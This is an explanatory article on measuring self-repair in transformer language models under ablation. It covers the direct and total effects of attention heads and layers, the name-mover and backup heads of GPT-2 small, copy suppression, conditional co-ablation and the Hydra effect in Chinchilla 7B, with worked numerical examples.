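# Measuring self-repair in language models from direct and total effects

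## Direct effect, total effect and the gap between them

Self-repair occurs in a neural language model when one component is removed and later components change what they contribute, so that the model's output changes less than the loss of that component alone would suggest. Researchers discovered it through ablation, a standard method of mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to reverse-engineer the computations inside trained networks. In an ablation, a researcher runs the model on a prompt, overwrites the output of one component, lets the run continue and records how much the prediction worsens. If it hardly worsens, the researcher might conclude that the component mattered little. Self-repair undermines this inference, because the component may have contributed a lot to the prediction in the ordinary run.

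A component's direct effect is what it adds itself to the score of the right answer. Its total effect is how much that score falls when the component is removed and the rest of the model is free to react. Self-repair is measured as the gap between the two. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien et al., 2022) reported the first known case in GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model with 12 layers, where some attention heads took over copying a name into the output only once the heads that normally did so were disabled. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz et al., 2023) reported something similar for whole layers of a 7-billion-parameter model at Google DeepMind, and *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) extended the measurement to single heads on ordinary text.

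### The logit as a sum

A transformer, the architecture behind these models, works on text cut into tokens (words or pieces of words). At each token position it carries a vector called the residual stream. Its layers alternate between attention layers, whose heads move information between positions, and MLP layers, small feed-forward networks that work on each position separately. Every layer reads the stream and adds its result to it. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) pointed out in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* that the stream is therefore the sum of the original token embedding and the outputs of all the layers so far. They also showed that an attention layer's output splits into a sum over its heads. A "component" can thus be a layer, a head or a single neuron, and the arithmetic is the same for each.

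After the last layer the model converts the final stream r into logits, one score for each token in the vocabulary, and a function called softmax turns the logits into probabilities. The conversion to logits has two steps. A normalization (LayerNorm or RMSNorm) divides r by a scale s, which measures the overall size of its entries. Then the unembedding matrix takes the dot product of the result with a fixed vector for each token. If w is the vector for the right next token, c₁, c₂ and so on are the outputs of the components (the embedding included), and b is a constant, then

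logit = (w · r) / s + b = (w · c₁) / s + (w · c₂) / s + … + b

The normalization also applies learned gains and, in LayerNorm, subtracts a mean, but these operations are linear and fit inside w and b. Only the division by s is nonlinear, because s depends on all of r. McGrath and colleagues fix s at its value from the ordinary run, which makes the logit an exact sum of separate contributions. Rushing and Nanda do the same.

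Raw logits can be misleading, though, because adding the same constant to every logit doesn't change the probabilities. A component that raised every token's logit by 1 would seem to help the right answer without making it any more probable. Both of these papers therefore centre the logits by subtracting the average over the vocabulary from each one. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) instead subtracts an average weighted by the model's probabilities. Both methods remove a uniform shift, but they can give different numbers for other changes.

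The other remedy is to take the difference between two logits, which cancels any shared constant. Wang and colleagues used sentences that introduce two people, such as Mary and John, then name John again as the giver of a drink and stop just before the recipient. In this task, known as indirect object identification (IOI), the model should continue with "Mary". They measured the logit of the right name minus the logit of the repeated one. GPT-2 small averaged 3.56 across 100,000 such sentences. A difference of that size makes the right name about 35 times as probable as the wrong one. Neel Nanda notes in *A Comprehensive Mechanistic Interpretability Explainer & Glossary* that this measure tracks the preference between the two names, given that the model predicts a name at all. It does not show whether a word like "the" scores higher than both. A head that raises the logits of both names equally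 has no direct effect on the logit difference, though it may well have one on the centred logit of "Mary".

### Two ways of taking a component out

Let y be the chosen measure, either a centred logit or a logit difference. Let c be the ordinary output of a component C on a prompt x, and let c̃ be the value that replaces it. For the total effect, the researcher substitutes c̃ during the run and lets every later component recompute its output from the altered residual stream. For the direct effect, the researcher makes the same substitution but keeps every later component's output at its ordinary value. In *Successor Heads*, Gould, Ong and colleagues (2023) do this for an attention head by subtracting its output from the residual stream at the end of the model and adding the replacement there, so the change doesn't affect any later layer.

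McGrath and colleagues state both definitions with the do-operator, a notation from the study of causality. Writing do(C = c̃) means that C takes the value c̃ whatever its inputs would have produced, and that everything depending on C follows from there. They treat the prompt as an outside condition and the activations as variables that it determines. Causal analysis has unusually good material here, because researchers know the whole causal graph and can set any variable they like. With M for all the other variables in the model, the normalization scale among them, and m(x) for their ordinary values on the prompt, the two effects are

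T = y(x) − y(x | do(C = c̃))

D = y(x) − y(x | do(C = c̃, M = m(x)))

With s fixed, the logit is a sum, so the second line simplifies to D = w · (c − c̃) / s. For a logit difference, w is the difference between the two tokens' vectors. Computing T requires running the model again. The scale s can change in T but is fixed in D, so a change in s contributes to the gap between them even if no head or MLP layer responds.

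A component's output at an earlier token has a direct effect D of zero on the prediction at the last token, even if the prediction depends heavily on it, because only attention carries information across positions. Definitions of direct effect also vary in the literature. Wang and colleagues use a broader definition than D, which blocks paths through other attention heads but lets a head's influence pass through the MLP layers.

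The researcher still has to choose c̃, the output that replaces the component's own. Zero ablation uses a vector of zeros, mean ablation uses the component's average output over a set of reference prompts, and resample ablation uses its output on another prompt. With resample ablation, the researcher usually averages the effects over several such prompts (McGrath and colleagues used 15).

A head's direct and total effects on a prompt depend on what replaces its output, so subtracting one from the other makes sense only if both come from the same replacement. Wang and colleagues regard zero as an arbitrary value, since later components may rely on a head's average output as a constant offset, and they found that zero ablation gave noisy results. They preferred the head's mean output over sentences with three unrelated names, which preserves the fact that the head is passing on a name but removes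 which name it is. McGrath and colleagues consider resampling the most principled option, because every replacement is then an activation that the model actually produces. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) places all three methods on one scale. It pairs each prompt with a partner that has the opposite answer, and assigns +1 to a component's ordinary value, −1 to its value on the partner and 0 to the midpoint. Zero and mean ablation fall at points that differ from prompt to prompt, and resample ablation should fall wherever the other prompt lies.

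### Signs and cases

Published papers disagree about signs. McGrath and colleagues and Rushing and Nanda subtract the ordinary value from the ablated one, so that damage comes out negative. Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, a study of how damage to models plays out at different sizes, write both quantities as losses: a "deficit" D, an "output harm" H, and a total repair of D − H. This second convention is easier to read, and it applies to D and T from here on. A positive value means that ablation lowers the measured logit, through the direct path alone for D and in the actual run for T. The self-repair is R = D − T, in logits, and the repair fraction is R / D, which equals 1 − T / D. (Gupta and colleagues use the letter R for only one part of their total.)

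Rushing and Nanda's own formula looks different:

self-repair = Δlogit − ΔDE

Here Δlogit, the ablated logit minus the ordinary one, equals −T. ΔDE, the change in the ablated head's direct effect when its ordinary output is replaced, equals −D. Substituting gives (−T) − (−D) = D − T, which is R.

In the paper's worked example, a head has a direct effect of 0.5 on the correct token's logit, but ablating it lowers that logit by only 0.2. In the paper's notation, the self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. Suppose the logit was 4.0 in the ordinary run. If the rest of the model had not responded to the ablation, the logit would have dropped to 3.5, but it dropped only to 3.8. The 0.3 difference is the self-repair, and the repair fraction is 0.3 / 0.5 = 0.6.

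The example approximates D as the head's original direct effect. This is exact for zero ablation, but for other ablations it assumes that the replacement contributes nothing to the right token. Rushing and Nanda find that this assumption is approximately true for most heads under resample ablation. If the replacement contributed 0.05, D would be 0.45 and R would be 0.25, so the approximation would overstate the repair by the same 0.05.

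When D is nonzero, D and T fall into one of five cases. Each case has a counterpart, with both signs reversed, for components that work against the measured answer.

| Sign of D | Size of T | Case | R | Repair fraction | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | T = D | No repair | 0 | 0 | D = 0.5, T = 0.5, R = 0 |
| Positive | Between 0 and D | Partial repair | Positive, smaller than D | Between 0 and 1 | D = 0.5, T = 0.2, R = 0.3 |
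| Positive | T = 0 | Full repair | Equal to D | 1 | D = 0.5, T = 0, R = 0.5 |
| Positive | T below 0 | Overcorrection | Positive, larger than D | Above 1 | D = 0.5, T = −0.1, R = 0.6 |
| Positive | T above D | Amplification | Negative | Below 0 | D = 0.5, T = 0.7, R = −0.2 |
| Negative | T = D | No repair | 0 | 0 | D = −0.5, T = −0.5, R = 0 |
| Negative | Between D and 0 | Partial repair | Negative, smaller in size than D | Between 0 and 1 | D = −0.5, T = −0.2, R = −0.3 |
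| Negative | T = 0 | Full repair | Equal to D | 1 | D = −0.5, T = 0, R = −0.5 |
| Negative | T above 0 | Overcorrection | Negative, larger in size than D | Above 1 | D = −0.5, T = 0.1, R = −0.6 |
| Negative | T below D | Amplification | Positive | Below 0 | D = −0.5, T = −0.7, R = 0.2 |

Gupta and colleagues found two of these cases in Pythia, a suite of models of different sizes trained on the same data, when they zeroed groups of the attention heads that retrieve the right name in the IOI task. In the model with 12 billion parameters, the heads' direct contribution was 0.851 logits and the output fell by 0.581, which is partial repair with a fraction of about 0.32. In the model with 410 million parameters, the direct contribution was similar, at 0.797, but T was −0.067, meaning that zeroing the heads shifted the output slightly toward the right name on average. This is overcorrection, with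 a repair fraction of about 1.08.

Before measuring, McGrath and colleagues expected amplification. Removing a layer should destroy its own contribution and might also break later layers that depend on it, so T ought to be at least as large as D. Amplification does occur, mostly in components that mainly provide input to later ones. Rushing and Nanda call a positive direct effect with negative self-repair "breakage" and do not count it as repair.

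Components like those in the lower half of the table do exist. Wang and colleagues found two heads in GPT-2 small, which they called Negative Name Mover Heads, that write against the name they attend to. Removing the direct contribution of either one raised the logit difference. Suppose a head of this kind has D = −0.5 and T = −0.2. Judging by D alone, removing the head should raise the logit by 0.5, but the logit rises by only 0.2, so the rest of the model offsets 0.3 logits. R is −0.3, and the repair fraction is 0.6, the same fraction as for the positive head in the earlier example. We therefore can't interpret a negative R as evidence against repair without knowing the sign of D. The average of R over this head and the positive one is zero, although the model offsets 60% of the direct effect in both cases.

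None of these numbers identifies a mechanism. McGrath and colleagues show this with two toy models in which an early component writes a value u and a later one responds. In the first, the later component always writes the negative of whatever the early one wrote, which they call erasure. In the second, it writes nothing while the early component is working and writes u when the early component is missing. Setting the early component to zero gives D = u and T = 0 in both models, a repair fraction of 1. But the first model's output was already zero before the ablation, and only the second had a backup. Rushing and Nanda describe an intermediate case, in which an early component adds x to a logit and a later one responds by subtracting 0.7x. If zeroing the first also stops the second from writing, the logit falls by 0.3x, against a direct effect of x. They count the remaining 0.7x as self-repair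 even though no component has taken over the first one's work.

### The difference and the fraction

The difference R keeps the units of the original measurement, so a reader can compare it directly with the logit it helped to preserve. It is also additive, so the mean of R over a set of prompts equals the mean of D minus the mean of T, and R on a single prompt splits into parts that belong to different responders. When Gupta and colleagues zeroed ten retrieval heads in GPT-2 XL, a larger relative of GPT-2 small, the repair was 0.97 logits. Of this, 0.32 came from heads that normally lower the logit of the predicted name and now lowered it less, and 0.51 came from all the remaining heads and MLP layers combined. The other 0.14 or so came from the change in the normalization scale.

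The direct effects of two heads in the same run add up, but their total effects don't necessarily, because one head may be the other's backup. Gong and colleagues found that removing name-copying heads together with their backups did far more damage than the separate removals added up to. The repair for a group of heads therefore has to be measured for the group as a whole, since it can't be calculated from the repairs of its members.

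Expressing the repair as a fraction of the direct effect D removes the units but makes components of different sizes comparable. A repair of 0.3 logits is 60% of a direct effect of 0.5 but only 15% of a direct effect of 2.0, and these percentages are more useful for judging how badly an ablation understates a head's contribution. The fraction is undefined when D is zero and erratic when D is close to zero.

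Matching the direct effects in advance also allows a fair comparison, without any division. The ten strongest retrieval heads contribute different amounts in different Pythia models, so Gupta and colleagues interpolated between ablations of different numbers of heads to estimate each model's response to the same direct loss of 0.5 logits. The 410-million-parameter model recovered about 0.55 logits, slightly more than it had lost. The 12-billion-parameter model recovered roughly 0.12, leaving a loss of about 0.38 at the output.

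## The name-mover heads of GPT-2 small: how much behaviour survives ablation

Indirect object identification is the best-documented case of self-repair, because researchers know which heads of GPT-2 small normally produce the answer and many of the heads that compensate when those are ablated. Wang and colleagues note that a prompt such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" can be solved in three steps: find the names, discard the one that occurs twice and output the remaining one, here "Mary". They generated their prompts from 15 templates, each in two versions with the names in opposite orders, and filled in random first names, places and objects. GPT-2 small gave the right name a higher probability than the repeated one 99.3% of the time, and the right name's average probability was 49%.

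### Name movers, negative heads and backups

Wang and colleagues traced most of this behaviour to 26 heads. Some of the earlier ones detect that "John" has occurred before. The S-inhibition heads in layers 7 and 8 then steer the attention of later heads away from John, the subject ("S"). Finally, three name-mover heads, 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0, attend to "Mary" and copy it to the output (9.6 means head 6 in layer 9, both counted from zero). To check that these heads copy names in general, the researchers calculated what each would write if it attended only to a given name. The name was among the top five tokens in over 95% of cases, compared with under 20% for an average head. Two negative name-mover heads, 10.7 and 11.10, also attend to "Mary" but lower its logit.

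Wang and colleagues discovered self-repair while checking whether they had missed any name movers. They ablated all three at once, and to their surprise the logit difference fell by only 5%. When they remeasured the direct effects after the ablation, the negative heads lowered the logit difference less, and head 10.7 even raised it. Several heads that had contributed little were now the main contributors. The researchers picked eight of these that belonged to no other group and had an effect above 2%, and called them Backup Name Mover Heads. They describe the choice as arbitrary, and the eight don't behave alike. Heads 9.0, 10.1, 10.6 and 10.10 resemble name movers. Heads 10.2 and 11.9 attend to both names equally and copy both, 11.2 favours the repeated name, and 9.7 attends to the second "John".

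Heads 9.0 and 9.7 can't change their output when 9.6, 9.9 or 10.0 is ablated, despite what the word "backup" suggests. All the heads in layer 9 read the same input, and 10.0 is in a later layer. The influence of 9.0 and 9.7 on the logits can still grow, because the normalization scale changes and later MLP layers may process the same output differently.

### Surviving margin and repair fraction

A fall of 5% from 3.56 is about 0.18 logits. Gong and colleagues removed the same three heads in 2026 and found a somewhat larger loss. The average logit difference fell by 0.28, or 11%, from 2.57 to 2.29.

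The two studies used different ablations and different prompts. Wang and colleagues replaced each head's output with its mean over three-name versions of the same template, whereas Gong and colleagues set it to zero. Gong and colleagues used a single template, in which the recipient's name always comes first, with 96 prompts for each of four random seeds. On these prompts, the intact model's logit difference was already a full logit lower than in the original study. Since both the ablation and the prompts changed, the two results don't establish which caused the larger loss. Some of the discrepancy may be noise, since completely removing the name movers lowered the logit difference by 0.23 in another experiment, where Gong and colleagues turned them down in steps. The effect of mean ablation also varies between prompts. In a graded test of two of these heads, Ahmad and colleagues found that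 it pushed head 9.6 outside its normal range on 40% of prompt pairs, but head 9.9 on only 8%.

Both percentages are shares of the task margin M, which is the logit difference in the ordinary run. They don't involve the direct effect of the removed heads at all:

surviving margin = (M − T) / M = 1 − T / M

The surviving margin is the share of the model's preference for the right name that remains after ablation, whereas the repair fraction, 1 − T / D, compares the damage (the total effect, T) with what the removed heads themselves contributed (the direct effect, D). Unless T is zero, the two are equal only when D equals the task margin, M. The head in Rushing and Nanda's example has a direct effect of 0.5 and a total effect of 0.2. If the task margin were 4.0, 95% of it would survive the ablation, as in Wang and colleagues' experiment, but the repair fraction would be only 0.6. Even with no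 repair, 87.5% of the margin would survive, because the head supplied only an eighth of it.

Gong and colleagues also measured the direct contributions of the name movers and the backups, so both quantities can be calculated from their results:

| Heads removed | Direct effect D | Total effect T | Surviving margin | Repair fraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three name movers | 2.52 | 0.28 | 89% | 0.89 |
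| Eight backups | 0.57 | 0.30 | 88% | 0.47 |
| All eleven | 3.09 | 1.30 | 49% | 0.58 |

For the name movers, the share of the margin that survives ablation happens to match the share of their direct effect that the model offsets, because that direct effect (2.52 logits) is almost as large as the entire margin (2.57). Removing the eight backups from an otherwise intact model leaves nearly the same margin because they contributed little to begin with, even though the model offsets less than half of their direct effect. A high surviving margin is therefore not evidence of repair by itself. Wang and colleagues had also shown that the name movers had large direct effects, and they saw other heads' direct effects change after the ablation.

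The last row shows that the eight backups are only part of the repair mechanism. Ablating both groups removes heads that contributed 3.09 logits, but the margin falls by only 1.30, so something else offsets the remaining 1.79.

### Dividing the repair among later heads

McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023), in *Copy Suppression*, divided the repair among the components that come after the name movers. For each such component c, including the MLP layers, they measured its direct contribution to the logit difference in the ordinary run, x, and again after the ablation, y. Its share of the repair is its own change divided by the sum of all the changes:

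share of c = (y_c − x_c) / Σ (y_i − x_i)

The two negative heads, 10.7 and 11.10, had a combined share of 39%. A head can have a positive share while still working against the right name. If a negative head contributes −1.5 logits before the ablation and −0.5 after it, its change of +1.0 counts as repair.

These two heads behave this way because of a mechanism that McDougall and colleagues call copy suppression. In the phrase "All's fair in love and", earlier components predict that "love" will come again because it has already appeared. Head 10.7 detects this prediction, attends back to the earlier "love" and lowers its logit, which makes the correct "war" more likely. To test how much of the head's effect this mechanism explains, the researchers deleted everything from its output except the suppression of strongly predicted tokens. Across a large sample of web text, the reduced head preserved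 76.9% of the original's direct effect on the model's predictions.

In the indirect object task, the name movers predict "Mary" and the negative heads partly suppress that prediction. Without the name movers, there is much less to suppress. McDougall and colleagues confirmed that the suppression depends on the name movers by replacing what the negative heads receive from them with activations from three-name prompts. The negative heads then attended almost equally to "Mary" and "John". The negative heads' 39% therefore comes from suppression that stops when its cause is removed, and no head has taken over the name movers' function.

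Backup heads respond in the opposite way. In the ordinary run, the name movers' output makes backup heads attend less to names, so after the ablation they attend more to "Mary" and copy it more strongly. McDougall and colleagues inferred this from the weights that connect the two groups, but they couldn't fully identify the signal. Removing the change in the obvious candidate, the part of the name movers' output that directly raises the logit of "Mary", barely affected how most backup heads responded.

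Wang and colleagues suggested that backups develop because of dropout, a training method that randomly disables parts of a network. But McDougall and colleagues also found a weaker form of copy suppression in Pythia models, which were trained without dropout, so dropout can't explain all self-repair of this kind.

It is not certain which ablation produced the 39%. The text of the paper describes removing all three name movers, but the caption of the relevant plot mentions only those in layer 9. The plot in the conference version of *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2024) shows the third name mover, 10.0, among the components that responded. If 10.0 was still active, the 39% is a share of the response to losing two heads. The figure also applies only to GPT-2 small. In the larger models Llama-2 7B and 13B, McDougall and colleagues found copy suppression on ordinary text,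 but on the indirect object task the heads did not separate into positive and negative ones.

Shares of this kind can exceed 100% because the denominator is a net change. Suppose that after an ablation head A's contribution rises by 0.9 logits, head B's rises by 0.6 and head C's falls by 0.5. The net change is 1.0, so the shares are 90%, 60% and −50%, and A and B together account for 150% of the repair. If C's contribution had fallen by 1.4 instead, the net change would be 0.1 and A's share would be 900%, even though A's contribution still rose by 0.9. Shares are therefore hard to interpret without the underlying logit changes, and ideally a paper would report the total increase and the total decrease separately.

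Gong and colleagues' measurements give a mild example of heads accounting for more than all of the repair. After the name movers were removed, the direct contribution of the eight backups rose from 0.57 to 1.68 logits, and that of the remaining 133 heads rose from −0.77 to 0.39. These increases of 1.11 and 1.17 add up to 2.28, compared with a repair of 2.24, so the heads' share is 102% and everything else in the model accounts for −2%. On these figures the backups supply only half of the repair, although Gong and colleagues credit them with keeping the loss of margin small.

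Even half may overstate the backups' causal role. In another experiment, Gong and colleagues removed the name movers and froze the backups, holding each backup's output at its value from the ordinary run so that it couldn't respond. This lowered the margin by a further 0.57 logits, only about a quarter of the repair. One likely reason for the difference is that other components make up for the frozen backups. Another is that freezing an output doesn't freeze the normalization scale, and a change in the scale alone can raise a head's direct effect.

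### Conditional co-ablation: finding backups by their growing importance

The shares above depend on knowing the right answer, because each head's contribution is measured along the direction from "John" to "Mary". Gong and colleagues wanted to find backups without that knowledge. The difficulty is that a backup may look irrelevant in the intact model. They demonstrate this with a small artificial model whose logits are

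base + [q + (1 − q) · b] · w

Here w is a fixed push toward some answer, q is 1 when the primary heads are present and 0 when they are gone, and b is 1 when the backup is active and 0 when it is ablated. While q is 1, the bracket equals 1 whatever b is, so ablating the backup has no effect and the gradient with respect to b is zero. An idle head that doesn't appear in the formula would give the same results, so measuring one head at a time in the intact model can't distinguish it from the backup. When q is 0, the bracket equals b, and the whole push depends on the backup.

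Their method, conditional co-ablation, therefore ablates every candidate head twice, once in the intact model and once after the removal of a primary set of heads that the researcher supplies. If S is the primary set and u the candidate, the score is

score(u) = E(logit change from ablating u when S is absent) − E(logit change from ablating u when S is present)

A head scores zero if ablating it has the same effect whether the name movers are intact or ablated, however large that effect is. A backup head scores high because ablating it has little effect while the name movers are intact and a much larger effect once they are ablated. GPT-2 small has 141 candidates (144 heads minus the three name movers), and the method needs 283 passes over the prompts in addition to the ordinary run.

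The function E condenses a change in about 50,000 logits into one number. Let v_i be the change in the logit of token i, p_i the probability of that token in the ordinary run, and m the average of the changes weighted by these probabilities. Then

E(v) = average over prompts of Σ p_i (v_i − m)²

E is the variance of the logit changes, weighted by probability. This is called a Fisher weighting because it uses the Fisher information matrix of the model's output distribution. Raising a single logit by 1 gives E = p(1 − p), where p is the token's probability, so E is 0.25 when p is 50% but only about 0.01 when p is 1%. For small changes, half of E approximates the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. The method also worked with ordinary squared distance instead of the Fisher weighting, but less well.

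E uses squared changes, so it doesn't show their direction. A positive score means a head's ablation effect has grown, but not that the head now helps the right answer. The score is also in squared logits, so it can't be compared with D, T or R.

The total effects in the earlier table show why the second round of ablations matters. Removing all eleven heads together causes a loss of 1.30 logits, but their separate effects add up to only 0.67, so the joint damage is 1.9 times the sum. Removing random sets of eleven heads did roughly as much damage as the sum of their separate effects. Gong and colleagues prove that the change in a head's ablation effect, before E condenses it, equals the sum of all the head's interactions with the three primary heads, whether singly, in pairs or all together. The method measures this sum without testing each combination.

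### How well the method recovers the known backups

To evaluate the ranking, Gong and colleagues used the eight backup heads from the original study as the correct answers. They scored the ranking by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen backup head ranks above a randomly chosen head that is not a backup. AUC is 0.5 for a random ranking and 1 for a perfect one.

| Score | What it measures | AUC |
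|---|---|---|
| Single ablation | Effect of ablating the head in the intact model | 0.603 |
| AtP* with GradDrop | Estimate of that effect from gradients, with a correction for cancelling effects | 0.665 |
| Conditional energy | Effect of ablating the head after the name movers are gone | 0.758 |
| Conditional co-ablation | Growth between the two conditions, as a difference | 0.941 |
| Direct-logit change | Change in the head's direct contribution to the logit difference | 0.971 |
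| Amplification ratio | Growth between the two conditions, as a ratio | 0.984 |

The best score from the intact model had an AUC of 0.665. Ablating heads only in the damaged model raised this to 0.758, and subtracting the importance each head already had accounted for most of the further rise to 0.941. Even then, the top of the ranking was fairly mixed, with only four of the eight backups among the top eight heads and about six among the top 20.

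The older direct-logit change, which McDougall and colleagues used for their shares, did better at 0.971. But this comparison favours it, because Wang and colleagues chose the eight backups by their direct effects after the ablation. Gong and colleagues therefore assembled a second set of five likely backups from the intact model alone, using heads that attend to and copy the right name but contribute little to the output. On this set, conditional co-ablation scored 0.983 and the direct-logit change scored 0.985. The simpler measure therefore works about as well when a researcher already knows the right and wrong answers, but conditional co-ablation has the advantage of not needing those answers.

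Several checks support the result on this task. Gong and colleagues searched 5,000 random sets of three heads for sets at a similar depth to the name movers that damaged the model about as much. With these as the primary set, the AUC fell to about 0.40, so the ranking depends on which heads are missing, not only on how much the model is damaged. Fixing the normalization scale raised the AUC to 0.983. Mean and resample ablation gave slightly higher values than zero ablation.

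The evidence that the method's top eight heads do the same job as the known backups is weaker. Freezing the eight heads after removing the name movers lowered the margin by 0.90 logits, compared with 0.57 for the known backups and 0.27 for random heads, so some undocumented heads on the list probably take part in the repair. But when Gong and colleagues removed the eight heads together with the name movers, the margin differed by an average of 0.99 logits per prompt from the margin without the known backups. They call this a close match, but removing random heads instead gave an average difference of 1.24 logits.

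No established list of backup heads exists for other tasks, so Gong and colleagues tested whether the score predicts how much repair each head contributes, as measured by freezing it. Across 12 combinations of prompt type and primary set in GPT-2 small, the correlation was positive in 11, but it averaged only 0.12. They also removed the main induction heads, which continue repeated sequences, from eight other models, and then removed ten more heads that the method had selected. Removing these ten did more damage than removing random heads in all eight models. On average, however, the heads selected by the gradient-based AtP* did slightly more, at 6.86 times the damage of random heads compared with 6.70 for the method, even though AtP* uses only the intact model.

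### A difference or a ratio

Gong and colleagues chose a difference for their main score, although the ratio had a higher AUC, because a backup's effect in the intact model may be close to zero. The ratio is then as erratic as the repair fraction is when D is small. Suppose ablating a head has an effect of 0.0001 in the intact model and 0.002 once the name movers are ablated. The ratio is 20, but the effect grows by only 0.0019. Another head whose effect grows from 0.05 to 0.15 has a ratio of just 3, though its growth is about 50 times larger. The difference ranks heads by how much their influence on the output grows, and it keeps the exact connection with interactions that Gong and colleagues proved.

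Ranking heads by the difference in their effect, rather than the ratio, makes small backups harder to find. An already important head with a modest increase can outrank a nearly dormant one whose effect has multiplied many times. On the indirect object task, the ratio placed all eight known backups in its top 20 heads, while the difference placed about six. Division caused no visible instability on this task, and the two measures' AUCs did not differ significantly (p = 0.064). The ratio matched the effect of removing the known backups as well as the difference did in margin, and more closely in the full output distribution. The ratio compares one candidate's effect in two conditions, so it is not a repair fraction. Neither measure can show how much of the name movers' 2.52 logits the model recovered.

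## Whole layers of Chinchilla 7B: compensation as a regression slope

A repair fraction gives one number for one set of ablated heads. With enough prompts, a researcher can also measure how repair changes as the direct effect grows, as McGrath and colleagues did for whole layers. Their model, from DeepMind's Chinchilla family, had 7 billion parameters and 32 layers and was trained without dropout.

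The researchers took their prompts from Counterfact, a collection of factual statements for testing methods that edit a model's knowledge. Each prompt gives a subject and a relation but stops before the answer, as in "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of" (baseball). For each of 1,209 prompts, they ablated every attention layer and every MLP layer in turn, at the last token position. They replaced the layer's output with its output on each of 15 other prompts, for a total of about 1.2 million ablated runs. They measured the centred logit of the token that the intact model ranked first, so "damage" in this study means a drop in that logit, whether or not the model's prediction is true.

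### Two measures of a layer's importance

McGrath and colleagues measured each layer's importance in two ways. The first is the layer's own contribution to the top token's logit. It approximates the direct effect D because the replacement outputs varied a good deal but contributed close to zero on average. The second is the total effect T, with damage counted as positive.

The direct measure exceeded the ablation measure on most prompts and in most layers. The two measures were poorly correlated except in late layers, where few components remain to respond to an ablation. In early layers, they differ because the layers have large total effects and almost no direct effect. In the middle layers, they differ because downstream components change in response to the ablation.

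The researchers found these changes by recording every layer's direct contribution in the ordinary run, then ablating one layer and recording the contributions again. When they ablated attention layer 18 on one prompt, attention layer 20 raised the top token's logit much more than before, while the other later attention layers hardly changed. They named this response the Hydra effect, after the monster that grew new heads when it lost one, though they concede the comparison is loose. Many of the MLP layers, by contrast, lowered the top token's logit in the ordinary run and lowered it less after the ablation.

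### Adding up the downstream changes

McGrath and colleagues considered these examples largely anecdotal, so they summed the response over all later layers and repeated the measurement on the whole dataset. Let a_j be the direct contribution of layer j to the top token's logit in the ordinary run, and a′_j its contribution after the ablation of an earlier layer. The compensatory effect is

CE = Σ (a′_j − a_j), summed over all attention and MLP layers after the ablated one

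The compensatory effect equals the self-repair D − T only if the normalization scale stays the same. To see why, let y be the logit in the ordinary run and s the scale, and measure every contribution with that same s. The ablation doesn't affect the layers before the ablated one. The ablated layer's contribution falls by D, and the later contributions change by CE in total, so the contributions now add up to

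A′ = y − D + CE

But the model divides by the scale of the altered residual stream, s′, so the actual logit is (s / s′) · A′. Subtracting this from y gives

T = D − CE − N, where N = (s / s′ − 1) · A′

and therefore

D − T = CE + N

If a logit is 10, a layer's direct effect is 2 and the compensatory effect is 1.2, the contributions after the ablation add up to 9.2. If the scale hasn't changed, the logit is also 9.2, and the repair is 1.2 logits, or 60% of the direct effect. If the ablation has shrunk the scale by 2%, the logit is about 9.39 and the repair is 1.39 logits, or 69%, although no layer produced the extra 0.19. A small change in scale can matter this much because it rescales the whole remaining logit, which is usually far larger than one layer's direct effect.

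McGrath and colleagues fix the scale at its value "in the forward pass" but don't specify which run they mean once a layer is ablated. They state that layers before the ablated one keep the same direct effect, which is true only if the scale comes from the ordinary run. On that reading, their compensatory effect doesn't include N. Gupta and colleagues use the same kind of sum but add N as a separate term, and in GPT-2 XL their terms sum to within 0.004 logits of D − T.

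CE is also a net figure, so it can be small even when individual components change substantially. When Gupta and colleagues ablated retrieval heads in the 12-billion-parameter Pythia model, the total direct contribution of the other heads, excluding those that suppress the predicted name, rose by only 0.07 logits. But when they held the heads whose contributions rose most at their ordinary outputs, the damage from the ablation grew by about 0.30 logits. Opposing changes in other heads may have cancelled much of the response in the total. Part of the difference may also come from later components reacting to the freezing.

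### Slope and variance explained

For each ablated layer, every prompt provides one direct effect and one compensatory effect. McGrath and colleagues plotted these as points and fitted a straight line:

CE = α + β · D + e

The slope β is how many more logits of compensation the line predicts for each additional logit of direct effect. The intercept α is the compensation it predicts for a prompt with no direct effect, and e is each point's distance above or below the line. The fit also gives the variance explained (R²), the share of the variation in CE between prompts that the line accounts for.

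The slope was below 1 at every layer past layer 13. McGrath and colleagues conclude that in the middle layers, where the response is strongest, the later layers restore about 70% of the lost logit. They don't explain how they got 70%, but it presumably reflects the slopes. The variance explained peaked at 92% at layer 23.

The 92% is independent of the share of the lost logit that the model recovered, as three invented cases show. Each case has three prompts, with direct effects of 1, 2 and 3 logits.

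| Compensatory effects | Slope | Intercept | Variance explained | Share of the total direct effect offset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 | 0.1 | 0 | 100% | 10% |
| 0, 4, 2 | 1 | 0 | 25% | 100% |
| 0.8, 0.9, 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 100% | 45% |

In the first case, the response is perfectly predictable but makes up almost none of the loss. In the second, the model makes up the whole loss on average, but a researcher couldn't predict the response on any one prompt.

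The variance explained (R²) also depends on how much the direct effects vary. With a slope of 0.7 and points that scatter around the line with a standard deviation of 0.3 logits, R² is 84% if the direct effects have a standard deviation of 1 logit, but only 18% if their standard deviation is 0.2 logits. One layer can therefore have a lower R² than another because its direct effect varies less across prompts, even if the model compensates for both in the same way.

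The regression helps to explain how D and T can be poorly correlated when D predicts the compensation so well. Leaving N aside, T is D − CE, so

T = (1 − β) · D − α − e

Compensation removes most of the part of T that follows D but leaves all of the scatter. If D explains 92% of the variance in CE, it explains about 68% of the variance in T when the slope is 0.7, but only 12% when the slope is 0.9. A weak correlation between direct and total effects can therefore result from strong, regular compensation. It could equally come from a response unrelated to D, so the correlation can't replace the regression.

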